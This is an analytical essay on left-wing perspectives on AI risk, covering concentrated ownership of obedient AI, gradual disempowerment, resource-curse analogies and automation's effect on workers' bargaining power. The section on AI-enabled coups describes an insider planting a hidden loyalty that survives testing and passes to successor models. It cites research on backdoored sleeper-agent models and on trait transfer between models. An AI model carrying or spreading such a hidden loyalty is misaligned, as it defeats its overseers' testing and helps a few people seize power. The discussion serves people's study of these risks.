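In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent by multiplying the probabilities he gave to six premises. He gave 80 per cent to the premise that people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act, and 65 per cent to the premise that unsafe systems, once in use, will seize power and do enormous damage. If ending competition for profit halved both figures and left the other four unchanged, his overall estimate would fall to about 1.3 per cent without any progress on alignment. Nobody has measured the true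 effect, and rivalry between governments might keep either figure from halving. But a socialist who accepted the lower estimate would still face a more than 1 per cent chance of catastrophe after a revolution, and would need alignment researchers to reduce it.

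## Concentrated control of AI as a catastrophe in itself

Much of the left fears obedient AI in the hands of a few people at least as much as AI that escapes human control, and part of mainstream AI safety has come to share that fear. If a public laboratory or a private company solved the alignment problem, its AI would do what its leaders asked, and everyone else would have to trust those leaders.

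People who talk about losing control to AI may mean any of three things:

- AI systems take control. They pursue goals that nobody gave them, and people can't stop them.
- A few people take control by means of AI. The systems do as they are told, and nobody else can resist the people giving the orders.
- Many smaller harms add up until society can't recover. No person or machine has to take control of anything.

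A test that finds a model perfectly obedient is reassuring about the risk of AI seizing power, but it can mislead us about the risk of people using AI to seize power, because an obedient model is more useful to a dictator. A human takeover can also lead to an AI takeover. A junta that replaced its soldiers with AI systems would have no human army to turn to if the systems stopped obeying.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

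The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the fullest account of how smaller harms might add up to a catastrophe. In the usual picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, typically the arrival of a misaligned superintelligence, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Toby Ord, whose work on existential risk she quotes, wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

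An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to a society every year, and each year the society repairs half of the damage it has. The damage never rises above 20 units. Now suppose the disruptions also weaken the courts, newspapers and public agencies that do the repairing, so that they repair only a tenth. The damage will then climb towards 100. If the society collapses at 50, it will get there from 20 in five years, even though AI does the same harm every year.

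Kasirzadeh's own scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake evidence has destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everybody. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official information riot. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

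One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy, for example, was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic. The wars at the end of her scenario might do permanent damage, especially if they were nuclear, but then much of the case depends on them. She accepts that researchers still need to simulate such cascades and identify the dangerous thresholds.

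If she is right, surveillance and disinformation deserve attention even from people who care only about existential risk, and there is much less reason to quarrel over distraction. But left-wing critics shouldn't depend on her argument, because border surveillance harms the people being watched even if it never contributes to a collapse. Her scenario also ends in chaos, so it doesn't cover a permanent oligarchy, which could be very orderly.

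### Obedient AI and its owners

Alignment in the narrow sense is about whether a system obeys, regardless of who owns it. Considering obedience and ownership together gives four cases.

| | A few people own the AI | The public owns it democratically |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys its owners | A success for alignment in the narrow sense; a catastrophe for most of the left | Broadly welcome to both, though they worry about different abuses |
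| It doesn't obey its owners | A catastrophe for both; the left blames the owners | A catastrophe for mainstream AI safety; the left seldom discusses it |

If one company had a superintelligence that did exactly what its chief executive asked, a researcher who cared only about obedience would have nothing left to do. But according to an article in The Conversation, a superintelligent AI could meet alignment's usual goals, such as preventing human extinction, "and still do immense harm". Few people in mainstream AI safety would call this company's situation a success overall, and Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters included a small group using a superintelligence to rule the world. Some might still accept the company as a temporary custodian if they trusted the executive. A socialist would answer that investors and competitors will influence how the company uses the system more than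 the executive's character will. Even so, if a company dominated the world for 30 years and then lost its position, that would not be an existential catastrophe.

If the public owned the same obedient system, democratic socialists would have much of what they want. Anarchists would ask who gave the orders on the public's behalf. A safety researcher would ask what a majority could do to a minority with such a system, and whether a government that lost an election would hand it over. If each citizen had a copy instead of sharing command of one system, no single person could dominate the rest, but any of them might use their copy to design a virus.

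Both sides would regard a disobedient system in private hands as a disaster, except for those on the left who think language models could never become capable enough to cause one. A disobedient system under democratic ownership is the most awkward case for the left, because voters can't correct a system that doesn't obey them. Socialists can argue that a public laboratory would be less likely to release such a system, since it could wait. But they would still have to work out what to do if it released one anyway.

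The two sides therefore want to avoid most of the same outcomes, but disagree more about which is likely. Whether someone has reason to work on ownership or on alignment depends on whether they expect AI to obey. But progress on alignment makes ownership more important, because a dictator can do more with a reliable system.

One way to avoid AI that obeys a few owners is to build systems that sometimes refuse them. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This is a real concession to the left's concern, but the model has to judge what is legitimate, and nobody can be sure that a model that disobeys for good reasons won't also disobey for bad ones. For revolutionary socialists, a further problem is that a model trained this way might well refuse to help workers take over the AI laboratories.

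### "AI safety on whose terms?"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had run the White House science office, asked this question in the title of an editorial in Science in July 2023. In his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar writes that they argued against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI's risks as part of the wider social systems it belongs to. A technical test can check whether a border agency's software follows its instructions. Under Lazar and Nelson's approach, researchers would also ask who wrote the instructions and what a wrongly rejected traveller could do about it.

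Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported objections to broadening the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted one name for preventing AI from killing everyone and another for making banks lend fairly, since they are different problems. He suspected that researchers who study bias were broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Albergotti added, by analogy, that the US workplace safety agency would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination and cut carbon emissions. Nelson replied that safety had always had a broad meaning, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was the one trying to narrow it.

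Yudkowsky is right that testing loans for bias and testing whether a model will escape are different jobs. But his example favors his argument, because fair lending is separate from extinction. The question of who commands a superintelligence is much harder to separate from alignment, because researchers can't align a system with someone's intentions without choosing whose intentions to use.

Lazar and Nelson left open who should set the terms of AI safety instead. Governments, like companies, can narrow those terms. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes the meeting as an attempt to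 reduce both present and future harms. A co-host, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, noted that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, suggested that developers would need to be more open about how they build their models before anyone could tell where the public should intervene.

### Artificial Power

The AI Now Institute describes control of AI as already concentrated. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, tells readers to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. It argues that a few technology companies have shaped the whole field around their own strengths. In about 2012, researchers found that they could greatly improve existing methods by using more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had both, and they hired the people who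 knew how to use them.

The dependence on cloud computing is the strongest part of the case. In early 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and others looked as if they might disrupt the market. Two years later, AI Now found that the leading companies were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). New companies still depended on the big technology companies for computing power and ways to reach customers, which AI Now thinks is why OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 63 per cent of the world's cloud infrastructure market in 2025.

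AI Now warns that if banks, hospitals and schools all use the same provider, one failure can affect all of them. Something like this happened in October 2025, when a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British banks, Britain's tax authority, Snapchat and Signal. Amazon fixed it within a day. The episode supports Kasirzadeh's point that failures spread through connected systems, but it also shows how quickly people can recover when the rest of society is working.

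Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. AI Now gives the example of Nvidia's failed attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Regulators objected, and Arm went on to sell its shares to the public and beat its quarterly forecasts. This suggests that governments can stop concentration if they act early. AI Now also complains that American subsidies meant to revive chip manufacturing did not stop companies from buying back their own shares.

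On capital, AI Now reported that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion, although investors valued them at $300 billion and $61.5 billion. It concluded that AI was a bubble and that no profitable uses were "even on the horizon". That now looks too confident, since OpenAI's revenue and Anthropic's market value have both grown a great deal, though neither is profit. Anthropic's rise also shows that a new company can grow very large, although it relied on money and computers from Amazon and Google. AI Now's better point is that a crash could leave the industry even more concentrated, because the biggest companies would still own the data centres.

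AI Now's evidence on political influence is mostly about what companies get from governments. State and local governments grant tax exemptions worth billions of dollars to attract data centres, and AI Now says companies use the supposed race with China to argue for more help and fewer rules. It names the court cases against Google and Meta as hopeful signs, but in September 2025 a judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI companies had started to compete with its search engine. In November another judge ruled that Meta did not hold an illegal monopoly. The judge in the Google case saw AI as a source of competition, which can be true even if AI Now is right about concentration, because a company may compete with Google for users while renting computers from it.

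### Armies and police

Military and police systems are the clearest current examples of obedient AI controlled by a few people. When such a system harms someone, it has usually done what its buyers wanted or made a mistake they were willing to risk.

In June 2025 the AI Now Institute (2025) quoted its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that choosing targets with AI that is only 60 per cent accurate is little better than flipping a coin. The comparison may understate the problem. If 10 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, and the system judges 60 per cent of fighters and 60 per cent of civilians correctly, it will flag 6 fighters and 396 civilians. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people it marks as targets will be fighters.

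In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. If the sources are right, the officers were what Doctorow calls reverse centaurs, approving a machine's output too fast to check it.

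O'Sullivan lists similar uses by police and border agencies. Police use face recognition to identify protesters, and other software to choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, which tend to be poor and non-white. Some border agencies have used AI to judge from asylum seekers' voices and faces whether they are telling the truth. AI Now regards immigration enforcement as the clearest case of coercive AI, because officials there routinely broke legal norms even before they had AI. Mistakes are part of the problem. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a security video. But better software would make some of these uses worse, because a government that can identify everybody at a demonstration is more dangerous to its opponents than one that often gets it wrong.

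None of this is an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, because voters and courts can still stop it. It matters to the argument because a government that wanted to rule permanently would need these same tools, and many are already installed.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Many on the left would agree with both of Anthropic's conditions. But few people were involved in the decision, and the public had to hope that either the company's executives or the administration would make the right choice.

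### AI-enabled coups

Mainstream AI safety was slow to treat the abuse of obedient AI as a subject of its own. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, identified extreme wealth as an "additional existential risk", but he worried more about AI-run companies becoming trillionaires than about the people who might own the AI. He calculated that $1 million invested for 150 years at the past century's returns would grow to $1.6 trillion. As he acknowledged, this ignores inflation, which at 3 per cent a year would reduce the sum to about $19 billion in today's money.

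*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about the people who own AI systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, an Oxford research group with close ties to effective altruism. They start from the fact that people trying to seize a country have always needed others' help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but some soldiers changed sides, commanders refused to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would need far fewer people.

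The report identifies three sources of danger. A government could build military AI that is openly loyal to the head of state instead of the law. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty while developing them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. The secret loyalty could lead to a coup like this:

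1. A company automates its AI research. A handful of people now direct work that used to need thousands, so fewer employees are in a position to notice anything wrong.
2. One of these people tells the AI systems to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him.
3. The model behaves normally in tests. It then helps to build later models and passes the loyalty on to them.
4. The government buys the models for its drones, supply lines and cyber defences, because it is afraid of falling behind other countries.
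5. When the armed forces depend on them, he gives the order, and too few human soldiers remain to stop him.

This route involves subverting an existing army. Davidson described two other routes in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

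Two experiments give some support to the third step. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls could pass from one model to another through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls, though only when both models were built on the same base model. Such a preference is much simpler than a plan to overthrow a government. The last two steps are guesses about how armies will behave, and an army that bought its systems from several companies would be much harder to capture.

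Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments use several AI suppliers and require military AI to obey the law. They want developers to train their models not to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties, and share their most dangerous capabilities with several parties so that nobody has sole access. A socialist could support all of this and still object that the companies would keep the same owners. Dividing military contracts among several companies makes it harder for any one owner to seize power, but it doesn't give the public more control.

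### A present condition or a future event

Forethought worries about a moment when somebody takes power illegitimately, so it treats the existing constitutional order as something to defend. AI Now thinks companies are already taking power in the course of business, by winning government contracts, shutting out competitors and making new firms depend on their infrastructure. It also accuses the industry of acting above the law. But breaking competition law is not a coup, so a company that came to dominate an economy this way might never trigger the safeguards Forethought wants.

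Forethought and AI Now also disagree about who the threat is. Forethought usually worries about an individual, such as a president or chief executive, and sees the other people in the institution as a protection against that person. It therefore wants a company's own staff to be able to notice a plot. AI Now sees the company itself as the threat, and would not be much reassured by honest staff if the company's ordinary business was the problem. Its report calls worker organising the clearest path to protection from AI companies, and also wants fixed legal limits on the most harmful uses and an end to companies evaluating themselves. Forethought's report is more useful for understanding a secret plot by a few people, which a union might never hear about, while AI Now's better explains how a company could become so necessary that no government dared to confront it.

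Forethought's position fits the concept of existential risk better in one respect. Power that the public can take back is not an existential catastrophe, however unjust, and most of what *Artificial Power* describes is still reversible. But AI Now can answer that a society rarely knows when concentrated power has become irreversible. If a government waits for a coup before it acts, it may no longer be able to. Kasirzadeh's account of declining resilience supports this answer, although she applied it to collapse, not tyranny.

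AI Now weakens its own case by insisting that the industry's power is "vastly inflated" and that its products often don't work, since products that don't work are unlikely to help anyone become a dictator. Its report also says that those who warn loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't fit Forethought's report, which gives regulators a new reason to distrust the heads of AI companies.

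### One project or many

The most practical disagreement is whether governments should concentrate AI development to make it safer. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Some people in AI safety have wanted a single national or international project for a different reason. They think developers who aren't racing each other can be more careful.

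In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson examined whether the companies should be merged into a single project. Merging them would end the race among them but might intensify the race with China. A single project could have better security but would also attract more determined spies. It would more clearly concentrate power, because it would have no domestic competitor to check it. Hadshar and Davidson were very uncertain overall but guessed that merging would be a mistake. At least on this question, then, these two, who also co-wrote the coup report, agree with the left that a safety measure can create the danger of tyranny.

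Suppose a single national project would lower the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 6 per cent, but raise the chance that its leaders seized permanent power from 2 to 8 per cent. The total risk would rise from 12 to 14 per cent, so someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the project, but someone who thought losing control was twice as bad, perhaps because it would kill everyone, should support it. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about centralisation.

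O'Sullivan objects that fear of extinction can settle this question in advance. If the species is at stake, he writes, public deliberation starts to look like "a luxury we cannot afford". He favours public or cooperative ownership of computing resources, and citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as face recognition. But he also suggests international agreements to limit the most dangerous research, which somebody would have to enforce. The left is also divided over whether to centralise AI development. Some socialists and post-growth economists want a public research body modelled on CERN, which would concentrate development as much as a Manhattan Project would, while anarchists and supporters of small cooperatives would want to disperse it.

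Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need central control, with international monitoring and emergency procedures like those for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she favours many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two approaches, and her nuclear comparison suggests a way to do it without leaving AI to a single developer. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors in many countries but doesn't run their power stations. An AI inspectorate could similarly check every large data centre while many organisations still controlled the AI systems. But it would need the power to have data centres shut down, and a government that controlled the inspectorate could close its rivals' data centres and spare its own.

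## Job loss and workers' power to refuse

Employers and governments depend on other people's work, and those people can refuse to do it. Workers use this power when they strike, and soldiers used it when they refused to storm the Russian parliament in August 1991. Much of the left fears that automation could take away this power as well as wages. A government could replace a worker's wage with a monthly payment, but if it later cut the payment, she would have no work to withhold in protest.

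If everyone walks out of a factory that makes $100,000 worth of goods a day, the owner loses that amount each day and has a strong reason to negotiate. If machines do nine-tenths of the work, the same walkout stops only a tenth of the output, and the owner can hold out ten times as long for the same loss. This assumes that the machines run without the strikers. If the machines break down within hours without maintenance, a few technicians can still close the whole factory, but an owner can replace or buy off a few technicians more easily than a whole workforce.

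Strikes can restrain governments too. In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. About 12 million Germans joined a general strike, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up within five days. If Kapp had had machines to run the power stations and ministries, he could have ignored the strike.

### Machines as strike-breakers

Marx called machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes", and thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made for that purpose since 1830. He cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer. After long strikes by engineers in 1851, Nasmyth brought in machine tools that a boy could supervise, cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750, and reported a considerable increase in profits. Marx also quoted Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system, on the self-acting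 mule, a machine that spun cotton with less help from skilled spinners. Ure thought it proved that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility".

Machinery also weakens workers who keep their jobs, because the people it displaces compete with them for work. Economists of Marx's day argued that a machine frees enough money to employ the displaced workers elsewhere. Marx answered with the example of a carpet factory that pays 100 workers £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine, which leaves none of that money to hire anyone. If the machine cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ at most 16 of the 50. Marx did accept that machinery could create jobs in other industries. If power looms made four times as much cloth, for example, somebody had to produce four times as much cotton.

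The mule turned out to be a poor example. The economic historian William Lazonick showed in 1979 that British mill owners still relied on experienced men to run the new mules and supervise their assistants. By the late nineteenth century those men had one of the strongest unions in the country.

Marx's account fits Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers much better than it fits the mills, whose owners still needed their mule spinners. In January 1986 Murdoch moved the papers to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where computers did the typesetting, and dismissed about 5,500 printers who had gone on strike. He kept publishing without them, with members of the electricians' union helping to run the plant, and the printers gave up after a year.

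### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They come from AI safety rather than the labour movement, and one of them, David Krueger, co-wrote the research agenda ARCHES. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems depend on people to run. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because a system that failed to keep its participants alive would stop working. If AI replaces the participants, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. The paper is the most developed account of what Bengio's 2025 report called passive loss of control.

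Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, the money goes elsewhere. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose to companies that don't, as in Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario. People also stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which makes the economy more dependent on AI.

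Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. If the model is right, a union that judged the danger by its members' pay would notice it only late. People might remain comfortable on payments from the state while losing their say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities.

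Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss most of what people read could keep such an ideology going without human followers. The paper doesn't connect this to unions, but strikes also depend on culture, because workers have to trust one another before they will risk their wages together. People who got most of their news and company from AI systems might find it harder to build that trust.

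States are restrained by their need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Police officers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the population its army comes from may lose the army's loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken each of these restraints. AI could generate most of the tax revenue, run the security forces and interpret the laws, and surveillance could stop protests before they grow.

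They also explain why a basic income wouldn't solve the problem. An allowance funded by taxes on AI companies would protect people from employers, but it would make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

One might object that retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in states that still need everyone else's work. Nobody has seen a democracy that needed very few people's work, so neither side can test its claim directly.

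### The intelligence curse

The closest existing cases are countries that live off oil or minerals. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on these "rentier states". A government that depends on taxing its people has a financial reason to build schools and roads, because educated people earn more and pay more tax, but a government that can sell oil has much less reason to do so. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with AI that can do most jobs to have even less reason to invest in people, because oil runs out and still needs some workers to extract it.

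The Intelligence Curse treats a government's coming to rely on AI for revenue, as oil states rely on oil, as the sign that the curse has taken hold. In 2022 taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue, whereas oil provided about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

The most useful comparison for the labour movement is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person per year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that autocrats with resource wealth built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. People could therefore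 make a ruler share the money even when he didn't need their work, if he feared they would revolt.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a ruler with advanced AI, who could identify most plotters early and defeat an uprising with drones. They think democracy has to come first, as it did in Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In a 2011 study covering more than a century, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Michael Ross thinks that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. The evidence gives more support to Drago and Laine's claim that the incentive exists than to their prediction that most governments will give in to it.

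### Where these accounts part from the left

Drago and Laine's argument resembles Marxism in that it explains political freedom by what the economy needs, and they call their explanation of society materialist. But their examples of bargaining power come from Silicon Valley, where companies have offered engineers shares, free meals and a laundry service to keep them from leaving. An engineer with a rare skill can bargain alone, but a cleaner in the same office can't, because the company can easily replace her, however much the office needs cleaning. She needs a union, and a law that stops the company from sacking her for joining it. Drago and Laine divide society into "powerful actors" and "regular people", which puts the engineer and the cleaner in the same group.

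Drago and Laine also disagree with socialists about ownership. The Intelligence Curse defends democracy and "human-oriented capitalism" against an economy that no longer rewards people. It proposes spreading AI widely, with tools that make workers more productive and models that follow each user's own judgement, so that many people own a small part of the new economy. Drago and Laine have since founded a company to build personalised AI, so they have a commercial interest in this plan. In The Intelligence Curse they cite Stalin as a warning against state control of AI, though they would accept a public fund that owned shares in highly automated companies. A Marxist would expect the small owners to lose out to large ones, as the handloom weavers did.

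Kulveit and colleagues worry more that power will pass to AI systems than that a few people will keep it. They speak of "humans" losing influence. Most socialists think this leaves out shareholders, who would gain influence for years, perhaps decades, before losing it.

The left also asks how well these systems serve people now. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example of an economy that works for people. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas all need to earn a living. They concede in a footnote that the coffee trade has problems. A picker on a poor plantation is as necessary to that cup as the customer, but she has very little influence over anything.

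Being needed doesn't give people power unless they are also free to refuse. Marx noted that the growth of English cotton mills increased the demand for slaves in the United States, whose number rose from 697,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1861. Cotton growers needed these people but gave them no rights. W. E. B. Du Bois argued in 1935 that enslaved workers eventually went on strike, when hundreds of thousands left the plantations during the Civil War, but they needed an invading army to make that possible. So even if AI never reduced the need for workers, a government could still take away much of their power by banning strikes.

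### What the job figures show

The best-known left-wing estimate of job losses comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labour and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior minority member, requested the study. It estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, or roughly six in every ten. That includes 89 per cent of jobs in fast food, 64 per cent in accountancy and 47 per cent in trucking.

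To get these figures, the staff gave ChatGPT the federal government's job descriptions and asked it to predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. They acknowledged that the result had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and that it described only one possible future. The labour law blog OnLabor noted that views differ on AI's effect on employment.

A language model's estimate of what machines could do is weak evidence of what employers will do. The method doesn't show how much a robot would cost, or whether customers would accept one. The estimate is that machines could replace 40 per cent of registered nurses, but a hospital that automates 40 per cent of a nurse's tasks may keep all its nurses and treat more patients. It is also strange for a critic of the industry to rely on an AI company's product to judge what such products can do.

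AI companies' sales material is evidence of what they want. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff found that the AI firm Artisan told businesses to "stop hiring humans". Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, listed "no workers compensation" as one of the trucks' advantages.

At a 2026 Sanders Institute panel, the writer Naomi Klein said the owners "want to be free from their workers". According to Common Dreams, she thought AI appealed to them partly because their workers organise and push back. The sales material fits the first claim but does little to support the second, because it is about costs. The motive may not matter much, because a company that automates only to save money will still find strikes easier to survive.

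Klein also said that the Industrial Revolution created huge numbers of jobs, whereas the AI revolution is meant to eliminate them. But Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, said that British workers' wages fell for 60 years during the Industrial Revolution as the country got richer. Wages did lag behind output, but Khanna overstated the problem. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Khanna's concern about jobs didn't lead him to dismiss extinction, which he called "a real risk".

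Layoff figures can make AI's effect on jobs look larger than it is. Rep. Foushee's office (2025) cited the 153,074 job cuts that American employers announced in October 2025, almost three times as many as in September. But employers announce cuts for many reasons, and in an ordinary month they lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people.

The most useful figures for 2026 come from payroll records. In August the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated their study of AI and employment, under a title that begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. That gap is large, but there was no sign of the mass unemployment that Sanders's staff described. Comparisons like this can't fully separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as high interest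 rates or too much hiring by technology firms after the pandemic.

If AI is behind the gap, it has probably affected hiring more than firing, which is harder for unions to resist. They can call a strike to defend a colleague, but a graduate who never gets the job isn't a member. Older workers may not notice the change until there are too few younger workers to take over from them on the picket line.

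### Unemployment and bargaining power

Some socialists hope that mass unemployment would turn people against AI companies. Others follow Marx in fearing that it would make workers too desperate to resist. The evidence on strikes, at least, supports the second view more than the first.

Twelve years after German workers defeated Kapp, Chancellor Franz von Papen removed the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. The unions considered another general strike but decided against it. More than five million Germans were out of work by then, and union leaders expected many of them to take the strikers' jobs. The unions may also have held back because Papen, unlike Kapp, had the president's authority and the army behind him. In Britain, where unemployment more than doubled in the early 1980s, union membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to about 10 million by 1990, though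 new laws against strikes also contributed.

American unions lost members in the first years of the Depression, then grew to more than twice their earlier size by the end of the 1930s, although unemployment was still high. A new law in 1935 protected the right to organise. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied a few important plants in Flint, Michigan, and stopped most of General Motors' production. Unemployment made people angry enough to organise and to elect the politicians who passed the 1935 law, but the strike succeeded because General Motors was selling cars again and couldn't make them without those plants.

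Mass unemployment caused by AI might produce the same anger, but demand for workers might not recover afterward. The unemployed could still vote, but they would face companies with a great deal of money to spend on elections. Sanders told the panel that AI interests had put $400 million into the 2026 campaigns with five or six months still to go. Workers who want lasting protection therefore have good reason to win it before the jobs disappear.

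### Using unrest to win a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2025), Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred propose almost the opposite timing. They want a long-lasting international ban on frontier AI research, and think that anger over lost jobs could produce one.

They were responding to fellow philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had suggested that preventing AI accidents might backfire, because if nothing goes wrong, the public stays complacent and never demands a ban. On this view, it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them as warnings.

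Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone may make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also doubt that such harm would lead to a ban. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fault they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win. The Hugging Face break-in supports part of their case, because it led OpenAI to pause some training, but no government banned frontier research.

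They argue that job losses are harder to explain away than a technical fault. Job losses also affect far more people than AI safety groups can reach, including small business owners. Unions already have experience of organising across borders. But the losses would have to come fast, because if they came slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers who lost their jobs one at a time might blame themselves for not learning new skills.

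Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while, and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They accept that this is ethically dubious, but think it less so than allowing accidents, because society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could help an authoritarian take power, increase the risk of war, or leave skilled and angry people willing to misuse AI.

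They would be opposing measures that unions have campaigned for. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that some in the safety movement could speed up automation while others built the alliance with workers. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out. If unions found out, they would be right never to trust the safety movement again.

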